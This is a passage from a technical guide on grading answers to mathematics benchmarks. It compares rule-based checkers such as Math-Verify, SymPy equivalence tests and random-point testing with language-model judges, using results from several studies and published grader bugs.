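| `x^2-2x+1` | `(x-1)^2` | no | no | no | yes |
| `\ln(x^2)`, where $x > 0$ | `2\ln x` | no | no | no | only if the program knows that $x > 0$ |

### Comparing text

An exact text comparison suits multiple-choice letters, but even a whole number has several spellings, such as `1000` and `1,000`.

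A normalised comparison applies the same rewriting rules to both answers before comparing them. The grader that Hendrycks and colleagues released with MATH in 2021 replaces `0.5` with `\frac{1}{2}`. That rule covers only one number, so `0.25` doesn't match `\frac{1}{4}`, and a list of such rules can't include every decimal.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's Minerva models in 2022, used a longer list of rules. They delete words such as "dollars" and "degrees", remove the commas from large numbers, and keep only the text after the last equals sign. The researchers wrote the rules after reading reference answers and responses from Minerva and an OpenAI model.

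Some of these rules can make different answers look the same. The printed code removes commas whenever only digits would remain, so the list `2,3` becomes `23`. It also reduces both `x=1, y=2` and `x=5, y=2` to `2`, so the two would match. The team took care to avoid such false acceptances on MATH, but anyone who uses the rules on another benchmark has to check them again.

NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a guide to writing graders, warns that open-ended synonym replacement can make a grader treat answers with different meanings as equal. The guide's sample code, which suits questions answered in words, deletes all punctuation, so it would turn the mathematical answers `1/2` into `12` and `-5` into `5`.

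### Comparing numbers

A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts the response if they are close enough. If $a$ is the response's value and $r$ is the reference value, the two usual tests are:

$$|a-r| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{(absolute)}, \qquad |a-r| \le \delta\,|r| \quad \text{(relative)}$$

An absolute tolerance can be far too loose for small numbers. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a grader accepts $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for $3 \times 10^{-8}$, although the first number is two thirds larger. A relative tolerance works the same way at every scale, which is why *SLMJury* (2026) uses one, with $\delta = 10^{-9}$. But when the reference is zero, it accepts only an exact zero, so it rejects $\sin \pi$, which ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates to about $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$. Adding a very small absolute tolerance to the relative one fixes this.

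Whole numbers need an exact comparison instead, as Xin's off-by-one finding showed.

Some graders round both numbers and then compare them. CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* rounds to six decimal places by default. Two almost equal numbers can round to different values. For example, 0.12345649 becomes 0.123456, while 0.12345651 becomes 0.123457.

The series problem from earlier shows why a numerical comparison can't enforce a rule about an answer's form. Its answer is 4/243, or about 0.0164609, and the sample specification rejects the decimal `0.01646`. The two numbers differ by about $9 \times 10^{-7}$, so an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would accept the decimal. The grader therefore has to check the form before it compares values.

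Agreement within a tight tolerance doesn't prove that two exact numbers are equal either. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than $10^{-12}$. A grader that compares 15 significant digits would treat them as the same.

Converting text to numbers can also go wrong. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026) compares normalised text and then tries to read both answers as decimals, which doesn't work for `2\sqrt{2}`. Its extraction pattern, as printed, stops at the first full stop, so it would take `0` from "The final answer is 0.5", an error that a numerical tolerance can't correct.

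### Comparing expressions

Answers that contain variables need symbolic comparison. A parser first converts each text into a structured expression. For `(x-1)^2`, the result is a power whose base is $x-1$ and whose exponent is 2. The program then subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies the difference:

$$(x^2 - 2x + 1) - (x-1)^2 = x^2 - 2x + 1 - x^2 + 2x - 1 = 0$$

If the result is zero, the answers are equivalent.

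A computer algebra check often fails when the program lacks information from the question. For positive $x$, $\ln(x^2)$ equals $2\ln x$. But SymPy treats variables as complex by default, and the two expressions can differ for complex numbers, so SymPy doesn't simplify their difference to zero. If the question states that $x$ is positive, the evaluator has to pass that information to the program.

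The parser can also misread an answer. It may read the mixed number `1\frac{1}{2}` as $1 \times \frac{1}{2}$, because two symbols side by side usually mean multiplication.

Simplifying an expression can take a very long time, so graders set a time limit. The Minerva code gave SymPy five seconds and marked the answers as different if it had not finished. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses the same limit for its symbolic check. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark based on a university mathematics competition, treats both timeouts and parsing failures as wrong answers. This makes grading predictable, but it also gives zero to a correct answer written in words.

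### Sets, intervals, matrices and equations

Subtracting and simplifying works for numbers and formulas, but other kinds of answer need their own tests. For example, `(1, 2)` could be a point or an interval, and the text alone doesn't show which. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) therefore identifies the type of the answer first and then chooses a comparison for it.

| Type | What the grader should compare | Equal answers | Different answers |
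|---|---|---|---|
| Set | elements, in any order | {2, 3, 5} and {5, 3, 2} | {2, 3} and {2, 3, 5} |
| Point or vector | each position in turn | (1, 9/2) and (1.0, 4.5) | (1, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Interval | both endpoints, and whether each is included | $[-2, 1)$ and $-2 \le x < 1$ | $[-2, 1)$ and $[-2, 1]$ |
| Matrix | dimensions, then each entry | entries 1/2 and 0.5 in the same place | a row and a column with the same entries |
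| Inequality | the relation, in either direction | $a < 2$ and $2 > a$ | $a < 2$ and $a \le 2$ |
| Equation | the solutions it describes | $x + 2y = 3$ and $2x + 4y = 6$ | $x + 2y = 3$ and $x + 2y = 4$ |

Equivalent equations can fail a test that checks whether their difference is zero. For example, $x + 2y = 3$ and $2x + 4y = 6$ have the same solutions, but moving everything to the left gives $x + 2y - 3$ and $2x + 4y - 6$, whose difference is not zero. A better test is whether one left side is a nonzero constant times the other. Here the constant is 2. This test still misses some cases, such as $x = 0$ and $x^2 = 0$, which have the same solution.

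The Minerva paper's grader for OCWCourses, a set of 272 university science problems, tests whether two parsed equations have the same structure. It would reject $2x + 1 = y$ when the reference answer is $y = 2x + 1$.

### How Math-Verify works

The documentation of Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describes three stages:

1. **Extraction.** The program tries text patterns from the most specific to the most general and starts with the last match for each. It returns the first match that it can convert to a SymPy expression.
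2. **Parsing.** It repairs faulty LaTeX such as `\frac13`, removes units, converts 10% to 0.1 and builds the SymPy expression.
3. **Comparison.** It compares the normalised text and the structure of the two expressions, then uses numerical and symbolic tests. Sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities have separate tests.

The first two stages depend on each other. If the program can't parse the model's final answer, it tries another match, which could be an intermediate result. A parsing failure caused by unfamiliar notation can therefore look like a wrong answer. The program also recognizes LaTeX only inside a box or mathematical delimiters such as dollar signs.

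Math-Verify can give a different result when the response and the reference are swapped. It accepts the interval $(1, 2)$ as a response when the reference is $1 < x < 2$, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. This stops a model from getting credit for copying an inequality it was supposed to solve, but it also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities. The evaluator can turn this restriction off.

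Hugging Face supports its claim that Math-Verify is the most accurate grader with one set of MATH scores. The score was 13.28% with Math-Verify, 12.88% with Qwen's grader and 8.02% with the Evaluation Harness, but wrong answers marked as correct could explain part of the difference.

The version of Math-Verify also matters, because two papers that used the library may have applied different rules. The release history in *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Kydlíček, 2025) lists 15 versions between 21 January and 27 February 2025.

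### How many correct answers rule-based graders miss

Zhang and colleagues marked a model's answers to the 5,000 MATH test problems by hand and compared their marks with those of four automatic graders. The original MATH grader matched their marks on 92.5% of the answers. Graders from two later projects, ToRA and DeepSeek-Math, matched on only about 86%. The grader that Zhang and colleagues designed matched on 97.2%, but they had also done the hand marking.

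Agreement also depends on how many answers are wrong. On a set of mostly wrong answers, all four graders reached at least 92% agreement, because it is easy to reject an answer that looks nothing like the reference.

Rule-based graders reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers the graders accept are correct, but the graders accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, the graders accept 35–58% of correct answers.

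Rule-based graders can do much worse on answers with complicated forms. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 750 responses to problems chosen because they were hard to grade or solve. Two of the graders come from verl, a software library for training language models.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| `math_reward` from verl | 10.1% | 0.3% |
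| `math_verify` from verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |

The paper's figures imply that about 52% of the responses were correct and that the three graders would have reported scores of about 5%, 35% and 21%. A grader that almost never accepts a wrong answer can therefore still produce a score that is far too low, although these error rates are not typical.

More advanced graders don't always give higher scores. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* counted a MATH-500 problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. Switching from a standard grader to Math-Verify raised Qwen3-14B's score from 78.0% to 84.4% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's from 95.2% to 89.4%. Some of that drop may come from Math-Verify rejecting correct answers that the standard grader accepted.

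### Why no program can settle every case

SymPy's tutorial warns that simplification can fail and that no method can always decide whether two symbolic expressions are equal. This second limit follows from a theorem Daniel Richardson proved in 1968, and it holds only for sufficiently rich classes of expressions.

One such class contains the expressions built from a real variable $x$, the rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$ using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression $E(x)$ in this class, whether $E(x) = 0$ for all real $x$. No perfect equivalence checker can therefore exist for this class, because it could decide this by comparing $E(x)$ with 0.

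Richardson's theorem doesn't apply to some smaller classes of expressions. For example, a program can always decide whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equivalent by expanding both and comparing coefficients. The theorem also concerns functions of a variable, while many benchmark answers are constants such as $\sqrt{8}$. For constants built from exponentials, logarithms and roots, Richardson later described a procedure for checking equality that always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true.

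Most benchmark answers are simple enough that parsing errors and missing assumptions are bigger problems than Richardson's theorem. If the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, they are equal. But because of the theorem, a grader shouldn't conclude that they are unequal just because the simplification doesn't reach zero.

SymPy's *Development Tips* recommends trying `equals(0)` when `simplify` can't show that a difference is zero. `equals` returns true, false or, if it can't decide, `None`. Python treats `None` as false in an `if` test, so a carelessly written checker can reject an answer whose equivalence was never decided.

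### Testing at random points

Another way to compare two expressions is to give the variables random values and calculate both results. If the results differ, the expressions are not equivalent, but if they match, the expressions might still differ for other values.

For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of such a coincidence. Let $P$ be a polynomial that is not identically zero, and let $d$ be its total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. If the program draws the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of numbers, then:

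$$\Pr[P = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}$$

Suppose the reference answer is $(x+y)(x-y)$ and the model writes $(x-y)^2$. Their difference is

$$P(x,y) = (x+y)(x-y) - (x-y)^2 = 2y(x-y)$$

which has degree 2. If the program draws $x$ and $y$ from the 100 whole numbers from 0 to 99, the chance of accepting this wrong answer is at most 2/100, or 2%.

At $x = 7$ and $y = 3$, the reference gives 40 and the response gives 16, so the program rejects the answer. At $x = y = 5$, both give 0, and the program would accept it. The two expressions agree whenever $y = 0$ or $x = y$, which is true at 199 of the 10,000 possible points, or 1.99%, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

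Three independent draws reduce the bound to $0.02^3$, or eight in a million. A single draw from a million numbers instead of 100 gives a bound of two in a million. These bounds apply to the chance of accepting one particular wrong answer. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many wrong answers the model gives.

The lemma assumes exact arithmetic, which is easy with whole numbers and fractions. It doesn't apply to functions such as sines, logarithms and roots, where the choice of points needs more care:

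- **Misleading points.** $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number but not between them. A test that uses only whole numbers would accept $x^2 + \sin(\pi x)$ for $x^2$, however many points it tried.
- **Domains.** $\ln x$ has no real value when $x$ is negative. If the question concerns positive $x$, the program should draw only positive points.
- **Branches.** $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when it is negative. If the question allows both, a test with only positive points would accept a wrong answer. Cube roots can also cause trouble, because computer algebra may choose a complex cube root of −8 instead of −2.
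- **Rounding.** $\sqrt{x^2+1} - x$ equals $1/(\sqrt{x^2+1} + x)$ for every real $x$. At $x = 10^9$, ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0 for the first and about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ for the second, so a relative tolerance would reject a correct answer.

Testing with fractional values of moderate size from the question's domain, and calculating with extra digits, is safer. A clear difference is then good evidence that the response is wrong. Agreement at many points is good evidence of equivalence, but there is no general bound like $d/|S|$ on the chance that different expressions agree.

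### One set of responses under three graders

In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post from May, Zhou measured how much these choices can change a score. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B answered each of the 500 MATH-500 problems eight times, giving 4,000 responses per model. They did the same for the 30 problems from each of two AIME years. Zhou then graded the same responses with three graders.

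The post calls these "base" models, meaning only that Zhou had not yet trained them further. In AI research, the term usually means a model trained only to predict text, but these models had also been trained afterwards to reason and answer questions.

The prompt required a final line beginning "Answer:", but the models had earlier been trained to use `\boxed{}`. Many responses had the box but no "Answer:" line.

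- **Grader A** looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares normalised text.
- **Grader B** does the same, but looks for a box if it finds no "Answer:" line.
- **Grader C** is Math-Verify, with its own extraction and comparison.

| Model | Test | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
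| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 65.42% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 2.92% | 68.75% | 70.42% |

Graders A and B differ only in their extraction rule, but switching from A to B raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by 59.60 points, or 2,384 more responses marked correct. The switch also reversed the ranking of the two models. Qwen3-14B was 16.5 points ahead of Qwen3-8B under grader A and 6.4 points behind it under grader B.

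Switching from grader B to grader C added another 18.20 points, or 728 responses. Zhou attributes this gain to symbolic equivalence and gives five examples that grader B rejected and grader C accepted, including `2\sqrt{2}` for `\sqrt{8}` and `\frac{1}{2}(p - q)` for `\frac{p-q}{2}`. But grader C also extracts answers differently, so some of the gain may come from extraction.

The AIME results help separate the effect of extraction from that of equivalence checking. AIME answers are whole numbers, which rarely need algebra, and moving from B to C raised those scores by only 1.3 to 3.3 points. If extraction had a similar effect on MATH-500, better equivalence checking would account for about 15 to 17 of the 18.20 points for Qwen3-8B. This is only a rough estimate, because extraction errors may affect the two benchmarks differently. For example, an extractor that cuts off nested LaTeX braces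 would lose fractions on MATH-500 but no AIME answers.

A direct test would use Math-Verify to compare the answers that grader B extracted. The increase over B would then come from the comparison alone, and any remaining difference from C would come from extraction.

Equivalence checking had a much smaller effect in the Minerva experiment. SymPy recovered about 4% of the answers counted as correct for the largest Minerva model, compared with about 19% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers had fitted their normalisation rules to the Minerva models' responses, and rules that work well for one model can fail badly on a newer one.

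Zhou's five examples don't show whether all the newly accepted responses were correct. In one example, $x^2 - 2x + 1$ is accepted for $(x-1)^2$, which would be wrong if the problem asked for a factored answer. Still, the normalised text comparison clearly missed many correct answers.

### Bugs in published graders

A grader can apply a sound method in the wrong order. In December 2025, NVIDIA's NeMo Skills, a set of tools for training and evaluating models, rejected "016" for a 2025 AIME problem whose reference answer was "16". Students enter 16 as "016" on the contest's three-digit answer sheet.

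Armstrong (2025), in *FIX math verify handle leading zeros and int literals cases*, traced the error to an early text comparison. When the texts differed, the grader rejected the answer without passing it to Math-Verify, which already handled leading zeros. The fix, merged on 4 December 2025, sends numerical answers to Math-Verify unless their normalised text matches. It also adds "016" and "007" to the grader's test cases.

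An AIME test has 15 problems, and evaluations often combine the two versions from one year into a test of 30. Wrongly rejecting one answer then lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points, which could easily change a model's rank. If the model answers each problem eight times, each rejected response lowers the score by 0.4 points, and it drops by the full 3.3 points only if the model writes "016" every time.

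The Minerva paper's grader for OCWCourses has a stranger error. If the response $a$ and the reference $r$ are almost equal, the printed code applies this test:

$$|a-r| < 0.01 \times \frac{a+r}{2}$$

If both numbers are −2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −0.02, so the code rejects a perfect match. It would reject every correct answer that is zero or negative, and 191 of the benchmark's 272 problems have numerical answers. Using the absolute values of the two numbers on the right side and accepting exact equality would fix this. Comparing every reference answer with itself would have revealed the problem.

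The same code runs a numerical answer as Python before trying to read it as LaTeX. In Python, `^` means bitwise XOR, not a power, so `10^3` gives 9 instead of 1,000. Running model output as code is also a security risk.

Such errors can spread because developers reuse one another's graders. For example, the copyright notice in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) also lists ByteDance, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The file belongs to the same family as Zhou's grader A.

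### The order of the checks

It makes sense to run fast, reliable checks first and leave difficult cases for slower ones. *Entropy Regularization* compares normalised text, then numbers, and uses algebra last. With the lessons from the bugs above, a grader could work in this order:

1. Check any rules about form on the answer as the model wrote it. For the series problem, this step rejects `0.01646` and a copy of the series.
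2. Compare the text after light normalisation. Accept a match, but don't reject a mismatch yet.
3. Parse both answers and compare them according to the type stored with the reference. Use exact arithmetic for whole numbers and fractions, so that `12/729` matches `4/243`.
4. Compare other constants with many digits, and reject the response if they clearly differ. Use a tolerance to accept an answer only if the question allows approximations.
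5. For formulas, and for constants that agree to many digits, simplify the difference and accept the response if the result is zero.
6. If something remains, test formulas at random points in the question's domain. Reject the response if the values clearly differ.
7. Record everything else as unresolved.

An early check that is too strict can stop a correct answer from reaching the later checks, as happened with "016". Accepting too much is just as harmful, because no later check will test a wrong answer that has already been accepted. Normalisation should therefore remove only differences that can't affect the meaning.

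Expressions that the grader can't parse belong in the unresolved group. *AutoVerifier* (2026) uses rules that can leave an answer undecided. One of them accepts "6.79" for "6.79 Nm" because the question already asks for newton metres, but it returns no decision if the response has an unsupported unit, several final numbers or an expression it can't parse.

The evaluator can send these cases to a model judge or a person, using the same procedure for every tested model. If neither is available, the evaluator can count them as wrong, but should report how many there were. The evaluator should count timeouts and parsing failures separately, because a longer time limit may fix timeouts but not parsing failures. If a reference answer can't be parsed, the evaluator should correct or rewrite it before grading any model.

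## Using a language model to judge equivalence

Rule-based graders often fail when two answers match only in the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a geometry problem with the reference answer $\pi/4$. A model answered 45°, which is the same angle, and a rule-based grader rejected it. Another problem asked for the number of points inside an $n$-sided polygon where its diagonals cross. The reference answer was `C_n^4`, which denotes the number of ways to choose four of the $n$ corners, and the grader rejected the equal expression $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$.

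A model judge can recognise many notations without a special rule for each, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a rule.

### What the judge receives

A model judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and either the whole response or only the extracted answer.

A judge needs the question to tell whether "50" means 50% or whether an answer should be in factored form, but seeing the question may lead it to start solving the problem. Huang and colleagues left the question out for general-purpose models to reduce this overthinking, but included it for graders trained for the task. The data company Toloka found that Qwen2.5-Math, a strong problem solver, was a poor judge because it often solved the problem instead of evaluating the solution.

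Sending only the extracted answer uses fewer tokens and prevents the working from misleading the judge. However, the judge then can't correct an extraction error. If the extractor returns 4/729, the first term of the series in the earlier example, the judge will correctly mark it as not equal to 4/243, and a correct response will get no credit.

The judge should compare the model's answer with the reference answer, not solve the problem itself. Comparing is usually easier. For example, a model can confirm that 12/729 equals 4/243 even if it can't sum the series that gives this answer. A judge that solves the problem may also get it wrong and then reject a correct answer. This is one reason a small judge with the reference answer did better than a much larger one without it in Chandak and colleagues' experiment.

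Some comparisons still need mathematics. The judge has to expand `C_n^4` to match the two polygon formulas, but this requires no knowledge of diagonals.

A judge model that treats the reference answer as correct will repeat any error in it. The judge can flag a suspicious reference answer, but the evaluator should correct the answer key separately and re-score every model. Otherwise, a model's score could depend on whether its response happened to lead the judge to flag the error.

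For the series problem, the instruction could read:

> You will receive a question, its reference answer and a response. Treat the reference answer as correct, and do not solve the question yourself. Find the final answer in the response. If the response corrects an earlier answer, use the corrected one. Decide whether the final answer has the same value as the reference answer. You may convert one notation into another. Accept a single fraction of two integers, even if it is not in lowest terms. Reject decimals, unfinished arithmetic, copies of the series, and responses that give several final answers or none. Write both answers and any conversion you need, then end with CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNCLEAR.

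The third paragraph repeats the rules from the sample specification because the judge has no other way to determine that this benchmark accepts `12/729` but not `0.01646`. A person can then grade the responses that the judge labels unclear.

The instruction also sets the order of the judge's steps. *Rethinking LLM Judges* supports this with tests on two sets of human-graded competition solutions. Structured reasoning often improved the judges' agreement with the human grades, while free reasoning often made the judges less consistent and didn't significantly change their performance. Those judges graded whole solutions, so the effect may be smaller for short answers.

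### How well judges match answers

Luong and colleagues tested a judge called AnswerAutoGrader on their olympiad benchmark, IMO-AnswerBench. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to find the final answer in a response and compare it with the reference. It is told to ignore the reasoning, give no partial credit, and try to prove the answers equal before calling them different. Human experts marked the same responses, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

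| Human mark | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 517 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 274 |

The judge accepted 98.5% of the answers that humans marked correct and rejected 99.6% of those they marked incorrect. Its marks would give a score of 64.8%, compared with 65.6% from the human marks. The paper's figure of 98.9% for the judge's accuracy on correct answers is actually its accuracy on all 800 responses.

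This is strong evidence that a capable judge can match short answers to hard problems. Luong and colleagues had made the task easier by rewriting questions so that the answer was a single number and by simplifying reference answers. For example, they shortened "$P \equiv -1$ or $P(x) = x+1$ for all $x \in \mathbb{Z}$" to "$P(x) = -1, P(x) = x+1$". A judge may make more errors on a benchmark whose reference answers were prepared less carefully.

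*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison with a model judge. It presents cases in which the symbolic graders of two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, fail, and reports clear improvements with the judge. These cases show that rules miss correct answers, but they don't settle whether a judge should replace the rules or only assist them, because a judge can also reject answers that rules would match.

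*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how many correct answers rule-based grading misses. A small DeepSeek model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and a rule-based grader called Prime Verifier marked the responses. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok 3 mini, then re-marked the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier had rejected. A response counted as correct only if both models accepted it.

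By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. They did not hand-check responses that either model had rejected, so the real number of false rejections could be higher.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct answers. There were about a million responses in total, four for each of 250,000 problems. If the grader accepted most of the remaining responses, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is close to the averages Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based graders.

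The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer. Formatting problems, such as missing spaces, came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Improving the algebra would not help much with ordinary language, because a computer algebra program can't parse a sentence.

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with language-model judges on responses to problems from MATH and three other collections. They used GPT-4o's marks as the reference. On a sample of 1,000 responses, those marks agreed closely with the marks of two human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table below compares Math-Verify with a small judge on the collections that were easiest and hardest for Math-Verify. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

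| Grader | MATH: precision | MATH: sensitivity | Skywork-OR1: precision | Skywork-OR1: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 99.9% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B as judge | 99.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 88.0% |

On Skywork-OR1, the judge and Math-Verify accepted almost the same share of correct answers, but about 5% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, compared with about 1% for Math-Verify. A weak judge can therefore add false acceptances that a rule-based grader would mostly avoid.

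The rules' sensitivity also fell as the models answering the questions became stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers are harder for rules to match. A rule-based grader can therefore understate the progress from one model to the next.

Some judges mark responses as correct even when they contain no answer, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may still be unreliable on unusual ones.

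### Graders trained for the task

Developers can also train a language model specifically to grade answers. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such graders with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each training example contained a question, a reference answer, a response and the correct verdict.

To teach the graders more notations, Liu and colleagues generated new versions of the answers:

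1. They rewrote each reference answer in a standard form.
2. DeepSeek-V3 produced one to three equivalent versions, for example by removing a root from a denominator or replacing a decimal with a fraction.
3. A computer algebra program checked that each version was equivalent, and experts reviewed some of them.

For the reference answer $1/\sqrt{2}$, this process could add the equivalent form $\sqrt{2}/2$. Training on these variants raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter grader from 84.0% to 86.7%. Adding examples based on judges' common mistakes raised it to 87.5%.

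The variants give a useful but modest gain. A computer algebra program had to confirm each one, so they mainly taught the grader to recognize forms that a good rule-based grader could already match. They are less likely to help with answers written in words.

Liu and colleagues then compared their graders with general-purpose models on a test set of difficult cases in mathematics, general reasoning, knowledge and science.

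| Grader | Accuracy in mathematics | Average accuracy in four fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 79.1% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.3% | 85.0% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4% | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 90.8% |

These scores are much lower than AnswerAutoGrader's because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases. They discarded responses on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, then kept mostly those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave different verdicts under different instructions. This selection puts the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage. All the graders had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may suit a trained grader better than a general-purpose model. The results show that a small trained grader can handle difficult cases well, but they probably exaggerate its advantage.

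*VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, tested whether trained graders work equally well in different fields and with different inputs. It uses 3,989 advanced questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B answered them in responses that averaged 4,553 tokens, and human experts marked the results. The graders saw either the whole response or only the boxed answer, and could write at most 8 or about 4,000 tokens, depending on the test.

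With whole responses and the longer limit, accuracy varied widely between fields:

| Grader | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Sensitivity in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B (trained) | 81.6% | 96.3% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 55.8% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 68.8% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.4% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 96.6% | 78.7% |

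xVerify-8B accepted 96.5% of correct answers in chemistry but only 55.8% in mathematics. An evaluator who had tested it only on chemistry would expect it to miss about one correct answer in 30, but in mathematics it missed almost half. Its accuracy in mathematics still looked respectable because it rejected most wrong answers.

Li and colleagues conclude that trained graders are stricter than general-purpose models. In mathematics, the results for xVerify-8B and Qwen3-14B fit that conclusion, but those for general-verifier do not. Although it is a trained grader, it accepted more correct answers than either of the others, and it had the lowest accuracy. The type of training a grader receives seems to matter more than whether it is trained.

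The input and output format also affected the verdicts. When output was limited to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and two of the trained graders gave no usable verdicts on whole responses, because they write out their reasoning first. xVerify-9B, which gives its verdict immediately, was 91.0% accurate when given the whole response and 89.1% accurate when given only the boxed answer. General-purpose models were more sensitive to these settings than the trained graders.

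There are two reasons for caution about these results. Every grader used the instruction written for xVerify, which may have helped the xVerify models. The sensitivities of xVerify-0.5B and xVerify-9B also swap exactly between the two output limits in every field, so one of the paper's tables probably has the two models reversed.

### Objections to model judges

Chandak and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer were too willing to accept answers, and Li and colleagues warn that general-purpose models risk accepting more wrong answers. Judges with a reference answer don't always lean this way. AnswerAutoGrader made eight false rejections and only one false acceptance, even though it was instructed to look for a proof of equality.

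Liu and colleagues note that language models and computer algebra tools usually accept an equivalent formula even when the task was to simplify the original one. The judge's instructions therefore have to specify when a question requires a particular form.

A grader's marks can also change with its instruction. Liu and colleagues tested several graders on another set of hard cases, first with an instruction chosen for each grader and then with the instruction supplied with the test. With the supplied instruction, accuracy fell by about 15 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 3.2 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.9 for CompassVerifier-32B. Three xVerify graders and one from Tencent did not follow it at all. The team also found no single instruction that worked for every dataset. For example, a set of Chinese questions needed an instruction in Chinese.

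Evaluators can still use a judge if they fix its instruction and version before seeing any scores and keep both the same for every tested model. Hua and colleagues found that a judge can even reduce the effect of the tested model's prompt on its score. But scores from different judge instructions aren't directly comparable, even if the same model did the judging.

Judges may also do better on familiar styles of writing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested strong judges on solutions written by high-school students and by language models to the same problems. The judges' failure rate was 28.7% on the students' solutions and 12.8% on the models'. Familiarity isn't the only possible explanation, since students may make more varied mistakes.

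That experiment concerned reasoning, and two short answers leave much less room for style. A judge that receives only `12/729` and `4/243` has little evidence of which model wrote the response.

AnswerAutoGrader provides a rough check on whether a judge favors its own responses, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the tested models. It wrongly accepted only one response, so its own score can't have been inflated much. The false rejections are more worrying. If all eight were of o3's responses, and each model wrote 400 of the 800 responses, o3's score would have been two percentage points too low, enough to matter in a close comparison. Re-scoring with a judge from another model family would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

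### Rules first, then a judge

A two-stage grader runs the rules first and sends only the responses they reject to a judge. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the rules accept 630 of these and no wrong answers. Suppose also that the judge has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

If the judge marks everything, it accepts 665 of the 700 correct answers and 15 of the 300 wrong ones. In the two-stage design, the rules first accept 630 correct answers, and the judge marks the remaining 370 responses, of which 70 are correct. It accepts an average of 66.5 of these 70 and 15 of the 300 wrong answers.

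| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Grading errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 630 | 0 | 70 | 63.0% |
| Judge alone | 665 | 15 | 50 | 68.0% |
| Rules, then judge | 696.5 | 15 | 18.5 | 71.2% |

The true score is 70.0%. The two-stage grader comes closest and makes far fewer errors, but its score is too high. The judge alone makes 35 false rejections and 15 false acceptances, so its score is two points too low. The rules prevent most of the false rejections but none of the false acceptances, because every wrong answer still reaches the judge.

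The two kinds of error can also cancel completely, as in the earlier example with ten questions. If only 500 of the 1,000 responses were correct, the judge's marks alone would give the correct score of 50%, even though 50 of them would be wrong.

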